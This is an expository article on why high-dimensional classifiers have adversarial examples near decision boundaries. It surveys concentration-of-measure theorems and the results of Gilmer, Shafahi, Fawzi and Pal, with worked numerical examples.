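# Why high-dimensional classifiers misjudge inputs near a decision boundary, and whether this limits statistical learning

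## Decision boundaries and the inputs that fall on the wrong side

In machine learning, a classifier is a rule that assigns each input, such as a photograph or a computer file, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most modern image classifiers are neural networks, which are layered functions with many adjustable numbers that a training procedure tunes on labelled examples. Such a network can correctly label more than nine in ten unseen images but mislabel nearly all of them after a change too small for a person to notice. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. Researchers have known since 2013 that neural networks are vulnerable to such changes, but they still disagree about the cause.

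### Regions, boundaries and margins

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, and the length of that list is the dimension of the input. A grey-scale digit from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten numerals, has 28 × 28 = 784 values. A colour picture from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for the larger ImageNet collection, has 150,528. Each image is a point in a space with one axis per value, and the distance between two points measures how much the corresponding values of the two images differ.

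A network computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest score, which divides the input space into regions that each have a single label. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the label changes. Between classes i and j, it consists of points where the two scores are equal, fᵢ(x) = fⱼ(x). In a d-dimensional input space, this boundary is a surface of dimension d − 1 (*Classification regions of deep neural networks*, 2017). It is a curve when the input is two measurements, and it has 150,527 dimensions when the input is an ImageNet picture.

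The margin of an input is its distance to the nearest point of the boundary. A short formula gives the margin when the boundary is flat. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020) points out that the exact calculation is intractable for a deep network. Researchers therefore run an attack, which searches for the smallest change to the input that alters the label. The size of any such change the attack finds is an upper limit on the margin, since a smaller one may exist.

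### Three ways to be wrong near a boundary

In a two-dimensional example, a sorting machine measures the length and width of beans from two equally common varieties, A and B. Variety A averages 11 mm by 7 mm and variety B 13 mm by 9 mm. In both varieties, length and width vary independently, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 mm. The best rule is to add the two measurements and label the bean A if the sum is below 20 mm and B if it is above. This rule is the Bayes-optimal classifier, the one with the lowest possible error for a given distribution of data. It still mislabels about 8% of beans because the varieties' measurements overlap.

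Some of the machine's errors come from this overlap. A bean of 12 mm by 8 mm is as likely to be A as B, so no rule that uses only these two measurements can do better than guessing.

Other errors come from a boundary in slightly the wrong place. Suppose the machine learned its rule from a limited sample and put the line at 20.4 mm instead of 20. A bean of 12.1 mm by 8.1 mm is more probably B, but the machine classifies it as A. Few beans fall between the two lines, so the shift raises the overall error rate only from 7.9% to 8.7%, and an ordinary test would hardly reveal it.

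A dishonest supplier may want to pass off a typical B bean, 13 mm by 9 mm, as an A. The machine's classification changes where length and width add up to 20.4 mm, so shaving slightly more than 0.8 mm off each is enough. The original bean was unambiguous and not unusually close to the line for its variety. The supplier can also deliberately aim for the thin strip, which turns a flaw that lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point on random beans into a reliable way to cheat.

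### Measuring the change and its effect

Let δ be the list of changes to an input, with one entry per dimension. The ℓ2 norm, ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σδᵢ²), is the straight-line length of the change. The ℓ∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞ = max|δᵢ|, is the largest change to any single value. Taking 0.8 mm off both of the bean's dimensions gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.8 and an ℓ2 norm of 1.13, while taking 1.6 mm off the length alone gives 1.6 in both norms. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. With a budget of 1 mm, the supplier succeeds under ℓ∞ but fails under ℓ2.

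The two norms differ much more in thousands of dimensions, because changing each of d values by ε gives a change with an ℓ2 length of ε√d. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a comparison of 186 models from the public leaderboard RobustBench, gives the usual budgets. On pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, they are 8/255 in ℓ∞ for CIFAR-10, 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet, and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and √3,072 is about 55, so the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 permits changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget.

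Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under the worst change within the budget. Researchers estimate robust accuracy by running strong attacks and counting the inputs still labeled correctly. An attack can miss a change that would cause an error, so the estimate may be too high but not too low. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's ℓ∞ comparison has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and an estimated robust accuracy of 75.28%.

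The distance from an image to the decision boundary depends heavily on how the network was trained. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured this distance around 100 CIFAR-10 test images. A standard network's accuracy fell from 95.25% on clean images to 51.43% when images could be changed by an ℓ2 distance of up to 0.1, and to 1.91% at 0.25. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, a change of length 0.25 moves each value by little more than one step on the 255-step brightness scale. A second network, trained on inputs altered to fool it (adversarial training), started lower, at 90.83%, but kept 79.93% at 0.25.

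### Three definitions of an adversarial example

Whether a classifier mislabels an altered input depends on which label its output is compared with. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three standards in the literature. Let h be the classifier, c the function that gives the correct label, x the original input and x′ the altered one. The bean example shows how the three standards differ, if the correct label for any pair of measurements is the one the Bayes-optimal rule gives. The original bean's measurements sum to 22, and both the classifier and the Bayes-optimal rule label it B.

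| Definition | Condition | Bean shaved to a sum of 20.3 | Bean shaved to a sum of 19.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | h(x′) ≠ h(x) | Yes: the answer went from B to A | Yes: the answer went from B to A |
| Error region | h(x′) ≠ c(x′) | Yes: the machine answers A, the correct label is B | No: A is now the correct label |
| Corrupted instance | h(x′) ≠ c(x) | Yes: the original bean was B | Yes: the original bean was B |

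Under the error-region definition, the altered input must land in the error set, which contains every input the classifier mislabels. The corrupted-instance definition suits tasks that involve recovering the original object's label from a distorted version of it. Robust accuracy uses the corrupted-instance definition.

All three definitions coincide when the classifier is right about the original input, so that h(x) = c(x), and the change is too small to alter the correct label, so that c(x) = c(x′). Diochnos and colleagues call the second condition truth proximity. Both conditions approximately hold for an accurate image classifier and changes that people cannot see, so experimental papers seldom discuss the differences between the definitions.

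In theory, changing a classifier's prediction can take far more changes to the input than producing an error. Diochnos and colleagues analyzed a case where inputs are random strings of zeros and ones, and the correct label is "yes" when every position on a certain list holds a one. Suppose the true list has 5 positions and the classifier has learned a list of 100. By their formulas, changing the classifier's prediction takes about 50 flipped bits on average, so it looks very robust. But at most 6 flips are needed to produce an error. The attacker sets the 5 true positions to one, which makes the correct label "yes", while the classifier still answers "no".

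By contrast, a perfect classifier has an empty error set, so it has no adversarial examples under the error-region definition. Under the other two definitions, it can still have many wherever inputs lie near the true boundary. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, note that impossibility results based on the error region cover only classifiers that make some mistakes, whereas results based on prediction change can extend to perfect ones.

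### The discovery of 2013

Security researchers were the first to encounter the problem, in spam filters, which spammers try to evade by rewriting their messages. Early studies covered only linear classifiers and others with simple geometry. Biggio, Corona and colleagues gave a general method in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013). Many classifiers assign a label by comparing a continuous score with a threshold, so an attacker can use the score's gradient to lower it in small steps, while keeping the input within a maximum distance of its starting point. They tested the method on detectors of malicious PDF files that counted keywords in the file's structure. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them. Adding five to ten was enough to evade a linear detector almost every time, and an attacker who had only 100 sample files for building an imitation of the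 detector did nearly as well.

In the same year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported the effect in deep image classifiers in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and coined the name "adversarial examples". They searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label, and found a barely visible one for every image they tried, on every network they studied. The direction of the change mattered far more than its size. On MNIST, changes found this way averaging 0.058 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) made one small network misclassify all of its training images, while random noise averaging 0.1 per pixel caused no errors.

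Changes made for one network also caused errors in another. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of the MNIST training data, made adversarial examples for one of them, and enlarged the changes to 0.1 per pixel. The other network mislabelled 43% of these images, compared with 2.7% of images altered by noise of the same size. This suggests that the errors are not accidents of a particular training run.

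The finding was puzzling because a network that generalises well to new images should also classify near-copies of them correctly. Szegedy and colleagues conjectured that adversarial inputs are extremely improbable, so that a test set almost never contains one, yet lie near virtually every test case, "much like the rational numbers". Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, used this analogy to construct a classifier that sorts numbers into positive and negative, correctly for irrational numbers and incorrectly for rational ones. A number drawn at random is irrational with probability one, so the classifier passes any random test, even though there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to every test case. They observed that this example does not explain why a network would learn such a strange rule.

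Later work supports half of the conjecture. Kůrková (2026), in *Robustness of Deep ReLU Networks to Misclassification of High-Dimensional Data*, studied networks whose units output zero for negative totals and pass positive totals on unchanged. Such a network divides the d-dimensional input space into flat-sided cells and gives a constant answer within each. If the network has n units and the nearest cell wall is at distance a from the input, a random change of length r leaves the cell with probability at most n·e^(−a²d/2r²). With 150,528 dimensions and a wall at a tenth of the length of the change, the exponent is about −753, so a random change will practically never leave the cell. The bound is weak for inputs very close to a wall. But when the nearest wall is at distance a > 0, the label stays the same for all changes shorter than a, so the errors cannot be dense in the strict sense that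 the rational numbers are.

The errors also occupy extended regions, although Szegedy and colleagues had described them as "pockets". Paiton and colleagues searched for up to 50 mutually perpendicular directions in which the boundary lies close to an image, and found that the distance to it grows slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next. Even a change of length 0.25 along the tenth direction alone cut the standard network's accuracy to 10.48%. Each class region also seems to be in one piece. In *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, Swaminathan and Akgün (2026) joined images with the same predicted label into 6,000 closed loops across six ImageNet classifiers. For every loop, they found a surface spanning it on which all the points they checked kept the label. Spot checks cannot exclude very fine holes, but the regions are probably large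 and connected, with edges that run very close to ordinary images in a small fraction of all possible directions.

### Why the errors exist, and whether they set a limit

Why does a classifier that is right about almost every natural input get some nearby inputs wrong, and does this limit what statistical learning, the fitting of rules to examples, can reliably do? As early as 2013, Biggio and colleagues asked whether such classifiers should be used in security-sensitive settings at all.

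Some researchers attribute these errors to the geometry of high-dimensional space. Under concentration of measure, almost every point lies close to any set that is not very small, including a classifier's error set. Critics reply that a robust classifier can exist because real images follow a localised distribution, with most of their probability in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, blame the largely linear behaviour of networks, which lets many tiny changes add up to a large change in the score. Others argue that a network's perceptual manifold for a class, the set of all inputs it assigns to that class with high confidence, is far larger than the set of images people would put in that class. Some researchers think an accurate boundary is learnable in principle but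 requires far more data than high accuracy on clean inputs does. A related view is that it requires more parameters or computation.

Whether these errors limit statistical learning depends on their cause. If geometry alone produces them, no future classifier will avoid them. If the cause is a shortage of data or computation, robustness would be hard to achieve but could become easier. If the errors come from what present networks learn, a different way of training might remove them.

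## The case that high-dimensional geometry makes such errors unavoidable

In 2018 four groups of researchers published theorems that derive adversarial examples from the geometry of high-dimensional space. The theorems hold for any rule that divides a space into regions, so they do not depend on how neural networks work. They all use the fact that in thousands of dimensions, a set that fills only 1% of a space, such as the set of inputs a classifier gets wrong, can still lie a short distance from nearly every point in the space.

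### Why a small cap reaches almost to the equator

The simplest example is the surface of a sphere with radius 1. In n dimensions, each point has n coordinates whose squares add up to 1, so the average squared coordinate is 1/n. When n is large, the first coordinate of a random point follows a bell curve very closely, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. The equator is the set of points where this coordinate is 0, and the north pole is the point where it is 1. In 500 dimensions the standard deviation is 0.045, and 99% of the surface is within a height of 0.12 above or below the equator. Any point could serve as the pole, so the same holds for every equator.

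A cap is the part of the sphere above a certain height. The table gives the height at which a cap with 1% of the surface begins.

| Dimensions | Height where the 1% cap begins | Angle above the equator |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.98 | 79° |
| 50 | 0.32 | 19° |
| 500 | 0.10 | 6° |
| 150,528 | 0.006 | 0.3° |

On an ordinary globe, the cap, which covers 1% of the surface, is a small disc around the pole, and most of the surface is far from it. In 500 dimensions, a cap covering the same share extends down to 6° above the equator. Almost all of the surface lies near the equator, so a random point is typically only about 0.10 of the sphere's radius from the cap.

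Errors that form a spherical cap are the most favourable case for a classifier, because any other arrangement of the same size puts at least as many points within distance ε of an error. This follows from a version of the isoperimetric inequality that goes back to the mathematician Paul Lévy. The familiar version states that a sphere has the smallest surface area of all shapes with a given volume. Lévy's version applies to sets on the surface of a sphere and uses the ε-expansion of a set, which is the set together with all points within distance ε of it. Among all sets that cover a given share of the sphere's surface, a cap has the smallest ε-expansion.

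The general name for this behaviour is concentration of measure. The standard way to quantify it is the concentration function α(ε), the largest share of a space that can be more than ε away from a set covering at least half of it. In n dimensions, according to *The Price of Robustness* (2026), α(ε) typically decays on the order of exp(−nε²), and the same rate applies to the expansion of any set of positive size.

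### How a small error rate puts errors near most inputs

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea on an artificial task. The inputs are points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must tell which sphere each point is on. No input is ambiguous, and a boundary at radius 1.15 would separate the classes perfectly.

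A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million random points from two concentric spheres, made no errors on 20 million new points, 10 million from each sphere. An attack then moved points in small steps along their own sphere, so that their correct labels could not change. It found errors at a mean ℓ2 distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

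Two-dimensional slices through the space show how the network could pass the test. In a slice along two random directions, its boundary was close to the ideal circle. In a slice along a direction found by the attack, the boundary was badly warped, and the network confidently assigned some points more than 2 units from the centre to the inner sphere. The attack found no errors with fewer than 100 dimensions, although it may have missed some. The mean distance to an error settled at about 0.7 with 100 dimensions and about 0.18 with 500.

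Gilmer and colleagues then proved a bound that holds for any classifier on this task. Let p be its accuracy on the inner sphere, at least one half, and let d(E) be the average distance from a random point on that sphere to the error set E. Then

d(E) ≤ O(Φ⁻¹(p)/√n),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies, and O(·) allows for a constant factor. The proof follows from the cap. By the isoperimetric inequality, the errors are farthest away on average when they form a cap. A cap holding a share 1 − p of the sphere begins at a height of about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, and a typical point near the equator has to climb about that far to reach it.

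For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. With a constant factor of 1, which closely matched simulated caps, the average distance to the nearest error is at most 2.33/√500, or about 0.10, in 500 dimensions. In 150,528 dimensions, it is at most about 0.006. Two random points on the sphere are typically 1.41 apart, more than 200 times that distance.

By the same formula, a small gain in robustness requires a much lower error rate. In 500 dimensions, raising the average distance to the nearest error from 0.10 to 0.21 requires cutting the error rate from 1% to less than two in a million. Even at an error rate of one in ten million, the average distance could be at most 0.23. For the network that passed the 20-million-point test, the average distance was 0.18, somewhat below the maximum the bound allows at that network's error rate.

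Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with eight layers and 29 million parameters, on training sets of different sizes. When the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance to an error was generally close to the bound, the largest distance possible for that rate. So on this task, the networks had no special flaw in where their errors fell. But the theorem does not explain why a network makes errors at all, and a simpler network with units that square their inputs can learn to make none.

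Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the argument to every space in which measure concentrates. They used the error-region definition, under which the altered input must itself be misclassified. They proved the result by expanding the error set twice, using only the concentration function α.

Suppose the classifier's error rate is greater than α(b₁) for some distance b₁. Then more than half of all inputs lie within b₁ of an error. Otherwise, the inputs farther than b₁ from every error would make up at least half of the space, and expanding that set by b₁ would cover all but a share of at most α(b₁). The errors make up a larger share than that, so at least one would lie within b₁ of an input in the set, which is a contradiction. Since the inputs within b₁ of an error make up more than half of the space, all but a share of at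 most α(b₂) lie within b₁ + b₂ of an error, for any further distance b₂.

This result applies to bell-curve distributions in n dimensions, the uniform distribution on a cube, and lists of independent symbols, among others. For such lists, the natural measure of distance is the number of symbols changed. Suppose each input has 10,000 symbols and a classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs. The inequality that Mahloujifar and colleagues use implies that an attacker can turn at least 99% of inputs into errors by changing at most 304 symbols in each, about 3% of the total. With a million symbols, changing 3,035 of them, or about 0.3%, is enough. Lowering the error rate keeps protecting against such attacks in higher dimensions only if the rate falls exponentially as the dimension grows.

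Their list of concentrated spaces also includes the group of rotations in n dimensions. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) uses an isoperimetric inequality on that group to show that convolutional networks, a common design for images, have adversarial examples when their weights are random.

### Why even a perfect classifier can be vulnerable

Neither of these theorems applies to a classifier with no errors. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) covered this case in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* by measuring the distance to the decision boundary rather than to an error. They used the corrupted-instance definition, which compares the classifier's label for the altered input with the correct label for the original.

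Their first theorem concerns classes spread over the unit sphere. Let c be a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the sphere, and let V be the highest density of that class relative to a uniform distribution. The proof has four steps.

1. Let R be the region that the classifier labels c. Since R covers at most half of the sphere, the rest of the sphere covers at least half.
2. By the isoperimetric inequality, the ε-expansion of the rest is at least as large as that of a half-sphere. An expanded half-sphere covers at least 1 − √(π/8)·exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2) of the surface.
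3. A member of class c is safe only if it lies in R and more than ε from the rest. The safe points are therefore outside the expansion and fill at most √(π/8)·exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2) of the sphere.
4. The class is nowhere more than V times as dense as a uniform distribution, so a random member is safe with probability at most V·√(π/8)·exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).

All other members of the class are either already misclassified or within ε of a point with a different label. In the theorem, ε is a distance along the surface, but the straight-line distance is shorter, so the result also holds for the ℓ2 norm.

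Suppose one class evenly fills the northern half of a 500-dimensional sphere and another evenly fills the southern half. Then V is 2, and a classifier that separates them at the equator is perfect. With ε = 0.15, at least 99.5% of the points can still be moved to the other label, but the correct label changes too, because the altered point has crossed into the other class. The theorem therefore shows that the classes are close together, but doesn't imply that the classifier makes any errors.

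Images with values between 0 and 1 fill a cube instead of a sphere, and no single shape is known to have the smallest expansion in a cube, so Shafahi and colleagues started from a space where that shape is known. When the coordinates are independent and each follows a standard bell curve, the shape is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. A set with half of the probability then grows to at least Φ(t) when expanded by t, where Φ(t) is the share of a bell curve below t standard deviations. Applying Φ to each coordinate makes the distribution uniform on the cube and shrinks all distances by a factor of at least √(2π), or about 2.5. A set that fills half of the cube therefore grows to at least Φ(√(2π)·ε) when expanded by ε.

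The cube theorem follows by the same four steps. Let U be the highest density of a class on the cube, where a uniform distribution has density 1, and suppose again that the classifier assigns at most half of the cube to that class. Then a random member is misclassified, or has an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance ε, with probability at least

1 − U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

The original paper printed the exponent as −2πε², which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues corrected in 2026 by going back to the proof.

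If a class is spread uniformly over the cube, U is 1, and with ε = 1 at least 99.3% of its members are misclassified or vulnerable. This case is extreme, because a classifier that assigns only half of the cube to such a class already mislabels half of its members. If the class evenly fills half of the cube, U is 2 and a perfect classifier is possible, but at least 98.6% of the members are still vulnerable.

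The distance needed does not grow with the dimension, although the images get farther apart. In 150,528 dimensions, two random points in the cube are typically 158 apart. An ℓ2 change of 1 spread over all the values is a root-mean-square change of 0.0026 per value, or two-thirds of a grey level on the 255-step brightness scale. In a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the same ℓ2 change is 4.6 grey levels per value.

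The theorem is much weaker for the ℓ∞ norm. The same formula applies, because the largest change to a single value never exceeds the ℓ2 length of the whole change. But an ℓ∞ budget of 1 lets an attacker replace the image with any other, and the formula gives a negative probability at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. Using Φ directly instead of the simplified formula guarantees a probability of only 6.3% for a class that fills half the cube.

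No theorem about all classifiers on the cube could guarantee more. Suppose two classes differ only in whether the first value is above or below 0.5, and the classifier looks at that value alone. An ℓ∞ change of 8/255 can then change the label of only 6.3% of inputs. If the label instead depends on the average of all 150,528 values, shifting every value by half a grey level can change it for about 99% of inputs. Vulnerability to small ℓ∞ changes therefore depends on which features separate the classes, not only on the geometry of the cube.

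Shafahi and colleagues also bounded the number of values an attacker must change if each change can be any size. With probability at least 1 − 2U·exp(−k²/n), a random member of the class is either already misclassified or can be made so by changing at most k values. For the class filling half of the cube in 150,528 dimensions, this means that at least 99% of members are either already misclassified or can be made so by changing at most 950 values, about 0.6% of the total.

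In all of these results, the attacker succeeds by causing any wrong label. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the cube theorem to attacks that aim at a chosen class. They assume that the classifier gives every class at least a fixed share V₀ of the cube. Their proof, like the one for general concentrated spaces, expands the chosen class's region twice. After the first expansion, by slightly more than √(ln(1/V₀)/π), the region covers at least half of the cube. After the second, by ε, it covers all but a share exp(−πε²). A random member of a class with maximum density U is therefore within the combined distance of the chosen class's original region with probability at least 1 − U·exp(−πε²).

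Suppose 1,000 classes divide the cube equally, each spread evenly over its own part, so that U is 1,000 and V₀ is 0.001. A distance of 3.4 is then enough to move at least 98% of a class's members to any chosen label, while 1.7 is enough if any wrong label will do. In 150,528 dimensions, 3.4 corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 2.2 grey levels. The extra distance needed to reach a chosen label does not depend on the number of dimensions. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that it becomes negligible in relative terms as the dimension grows. This is true when the permitted change per value stays fixed, because the total length of the change then grows with √n. In their experiments on three image collections, aiming at a chosen class required a larger mean squared change, but the difference shrank as image resolution increased.

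### Images from a smooth generator

Real photographs do not fill a cube evenly. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) uses a more realistic model, in which a generator turns d random numbers into an image. These numbers, called latent variables, are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The generator must be smooth, meaning that changing the latent variables by a distance t changes the image by at most L·t, for some constant L.

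If no class accounts for more than half of the images, then for any classifier the probability that a change of size η or less alters the label is at least

1 − √(π/2)·exp(−η²/(2L²)).

The proof gives each set of latent variables the label of its image and applies the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to the resulting regions. The smoothness condition then converts distances between latent variables into distances between images. With η = 2L, the probability exceeds 80%. If the images are scaled to have the same average length as the latent variables, about √d, a change of 2L is a fraction 2L/√d of that length. For L = 1, this is 20% with 100 latent variables and 2% with 10,000. The fraction depends on the number of latent variables, which can be far smaller than the number of pixels.

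More classes make the guarantee stronger. With L = 1 and equally common classes, under the general form of the theorem, half of all images are within 0.67 of a different label when there are two classes, 0.36 when there are ten, and 0.20 when there are 1,000. A classifier can reach these limits only if its boundaries are flat in terms of the latent variables. Fawzi and colleagues contrast such a classifier with one that divides the space of 100 latent variables into a checkerboard of unit cells. A change of 0.05 is enough to alter the checkerboard classifier's label for at least 99% of inputs, compared with 4% for a single flat boundary.

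The altered image in this theorem is always one that the generator could have produced, so adversarial examples need not be unnatural inputs unlike those the classifier was trained on. An attacker who can make any change may succeed with a smaller one. Fawzi and colleagues proved that a defender can limit this advantage by replacing each input with the nearest image the generator can produce and classifying that image instead. The smallest arbitrary change that alters the classification is then at least half as large as the smallest change that does so using only images the generator can produce.

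The theorem also offers an explanation for why changes made to fool one network often fool another, as Szegedy and colleagues found. If two classifiers disagree on at most a share δ of images, and no class's share comes within δ of one half, then a single small change alters both answers with nearly the same probability as before, reduced by 2δ. Two accurate classifiers rarely disagree, so they share most of their vulnerable inputs.

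Fawzi and colleagues calculated the limits for CIFAR-10 using a trained generator with 100 latent variables. They estimated that a quarter of the images must have an adversarial example within 10% of the image's length. In practice, a change of 0.02% of the image's length was enough for a quarter of the images with an accurate standard network, and 0.2% with an adversarially trained one. These distances are about 500 and 50 times smaller than the limit. The true limit may be tighter, because the estimate of the generator's smoothness may be too cautious. For changes in the latent variables, where smoothness plays no part, the limit was only about five times the measured distance. Even so, classifiers much more robust than the ones tested are possible under the geometry of this model.

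Since the theorem covers every classifier, it also covers human vision. If natural images came from a smooth generator with very many latent variables, tiny changes to most of them would alter what people see. Fawzi and colleagues concluded that if people are robust to small changes, no such generator can describe natural images. Their own generator with 100 latent variables does not conflict with human robustness, because the changes involved are large enough for people to notice.

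### What the theorems assume and what follows

The first two theorems in the table cover only classifiers that make some errors, while the other three are what *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) calls classifier-independent.

| Theorem | Assumption about the data | Assumption about the classifier | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Uniform on a sphere | Error rate 1 − p above zero | Average distance to an error is at most of order Φ⁻¹(p)/√n |
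| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Any distribution with concentration function α | Error rate above α(b₁) | At least 1 − α(b₂) of inputs are within b₁ + b₂ of an error |
| Shafahi and colleagues, cube | Class density at most U | Class region at most half of the cube | At least 1 − U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε) of the class is misclassified or within ε of another label |
| Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues | Class density at most U | Every class region at least V₀ of the cube | At least 1 − U·exp(−πε²) of the class is within ε + √(ln(1/V₀)/π) of a chosen label |
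| Fawzi and colleagues | Smooth generator with bell-curve latent variables | No class above half of the images | At least 1 − √(π/2)·exp(−η²/(2L²)) of images are within η of another label |

When the first two theorems apply, a classifier can become more robust only by making fewer errors. Better training cannot overcome the limits set by the other three. Those three guarantee that a nearby input with another label exists, but Shafahi and colleagues note that finding it could be computationally hard. They also note that a classifier could decline to label most of the cube. An attacker could then easily push images into the unlabelled region, but would find it harder to get a specific wrong label.

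The condition that a class region must cover at most half of the space is mild, because at most one region can be larger than that. The condition on density is far more restrictive. If a class evenly fills a smaller cube that spans 90% of the range of each value, its density is (1/0.9)ⁿ, which grows exponentially with the dimension n. The cube theorem guarantees nothing for this class until the root-mean-square change reaches about 47 grey levels per value, compared with two-thirds of a grey level for the uniform class in 150,528 dimensions.

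People classify a photograph the same way when its pixel values shift by two-thirds of a grey level, so the classes that people recognise cannot be spread through the cube at low density. Zhao (2026), in the deep-learning theory monograph *From Approximation to Emergence*, also treats the sphere bound as a warning about geometry and doubts that it explains practical adversarial examples by itself. The small cube is a simple case of a localised distribution. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that the image classes they measured were so localised that the cube theorem guarantees nothing about them for changes of the size that cause errors in real networks.

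## The case that a robust classifier can exist

The sphere and cube theorems of Shafahi and colleagues apply to every classifier, but they imply little about a class that occupies a very small part of the space. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) studied this case in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*. They proved that a robust classifier exists whenever the classes are concentrated in regions that lie far enough apart. They also proved a partial converse: a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in a very small region.

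### How high density empties the guarantee

The cube theorem's guarantee, 1 − U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε), shrinks as a class's highest density U rises. If U grows exponentially with the dimension n, so that U = exp(an) for some constant a, the guarantee is below zero, and therefore empty, until ε reaches roughly √(an/π). An ℓ2 change of that length alters each value by a root-mean-square amount of √(a/π), whatever the dimension. If a = 0.01, the density rises by only 1% with each added dimension, yet in 150,528 dimensions the theorem guarantees nothing for root-mean-square changes smaller than about 14 grey levels per value.

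Enlarging the images in a class raises the density of that class. If every pixel of an MNIST digit is replaced with a b × b block of identical pixels, the new image has b² times as many dimensions, and the ℓ2 distance between any two images grows by a factor of b. Shafahi and colleagues proved that the best achievable robustness also grows by exactly b. It grows by at least that much because a classifier can average each block of the large image and give the result to a classifier built for small images. Averaging shrinks any change by a factor of at least b, so if the small-image classifier withstands changes of length ε, the combined one withstands changes of length bε. Enlarged digits are therefore no harder to protect than the originals, although they have many more dimensions.

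### Why robustness requires localised classes

A distribution in n dimensions is localised if some set S contains at least 1 − b of its probability and has a volume of at most C·exp(−an), for constants a, b and C. Pal and colleagues call such distributions "concentrated", which is easily confused with concentration of measure. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) calls them "localized" and compares localisation with concentration of measure on cubes of different sizes. A distribution can have both properties. For example, a class spread evenly over a cube with sides of 0.2 is localised because the cube's volume is 0.2ⁿ, but measure still concentrates inside the cube.

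The proof that robustness implies localisation assumes that all inputs lie in a ball of radius 1 and that the data stay more than ε from its edge. Suppose a classifier's error rate is at most δ even when each input is changed in the worst possible way within an ℓ2 distance of ε.

1. This error rate is an average over the classes, so it is at most δ for at least one class, k. Let A be the region that the classifier labels k.
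2. A member of class k is safe only if it lies in A and at least ε from the outside of A. Call the set of all such points the core of A. The core contains at least 1 − δ of the class.
3. Draw a ball of radius ε around every point of the core. Together these balls still fit inside A. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, which bounds from below the volume of two sets added together, vol(A)^(1/n) ≥ vol(core)^(1/n) + ε·vol(B)^(1/n), where B is the ball of radius 1.
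4. Since A fits inside B, vol(B) is at least vol(A). Substituting vol(A) for vol(B) and rearranging gives vol(core) ≤ (1 − ε)ⁿ·vol(A) ≤ exp(−nε)·vol(A).

Class k is therefore localised, with a = ε and b = δ. If all K classes are equally common, each is localised, with b = Kδ.

The last step reflects how much of a high-dimensional region lies near its boundary. A ball in three dimensions keeps 97% of its volume when its radius shrinks by 1%. In 784 dimensions it keeps 0.04%, and in 3,072 dimensions about 4 parts in 10¹⁴. A class can be safe only if it avoids this outer layer, which makes up nearly all of the region.

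However, much of this result follows from the assumption that the data stay more than ε from the edge of the ball. Such data lie in a ball of radius 1 − ε, which has at most exp(−nε) of the full volume, whatever the classifier does. Having a robust classifier only sharpens this bound, because it lets us compare the class with its own region instead of with the whole ball.

Shafahi and colleagues' argument gives a similar result without this assumption for images in the pixel cube, many of which have pure black or white pixels and so lie on its edge. If a classifier assigns at most half of the cube to a class, the safe points in that region fill at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε) of the cube. If the classifier withstands a fixed root-mean-square change of r per value, then ε = r√n, and the safe share shrinks at least as fast as exp(−πr²n). A class made up mostly of safe points must therefore be localised.

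### Why separated classes are enough

Localisation alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because all the classes might occupy the same small region. Pal and colleagues therefore also require the classes to be separated. In a strongly localised distribution, each class k has a set Sₖ that contains at least a share 1 − δ of the class's members, and at most a share γ of the class's members lie within 2ε of another class's set. They prove that, for such a distribution, some classifier has an error rate of at most δ + γ even when inputs are changed by up to ε in ℓ2 distance.

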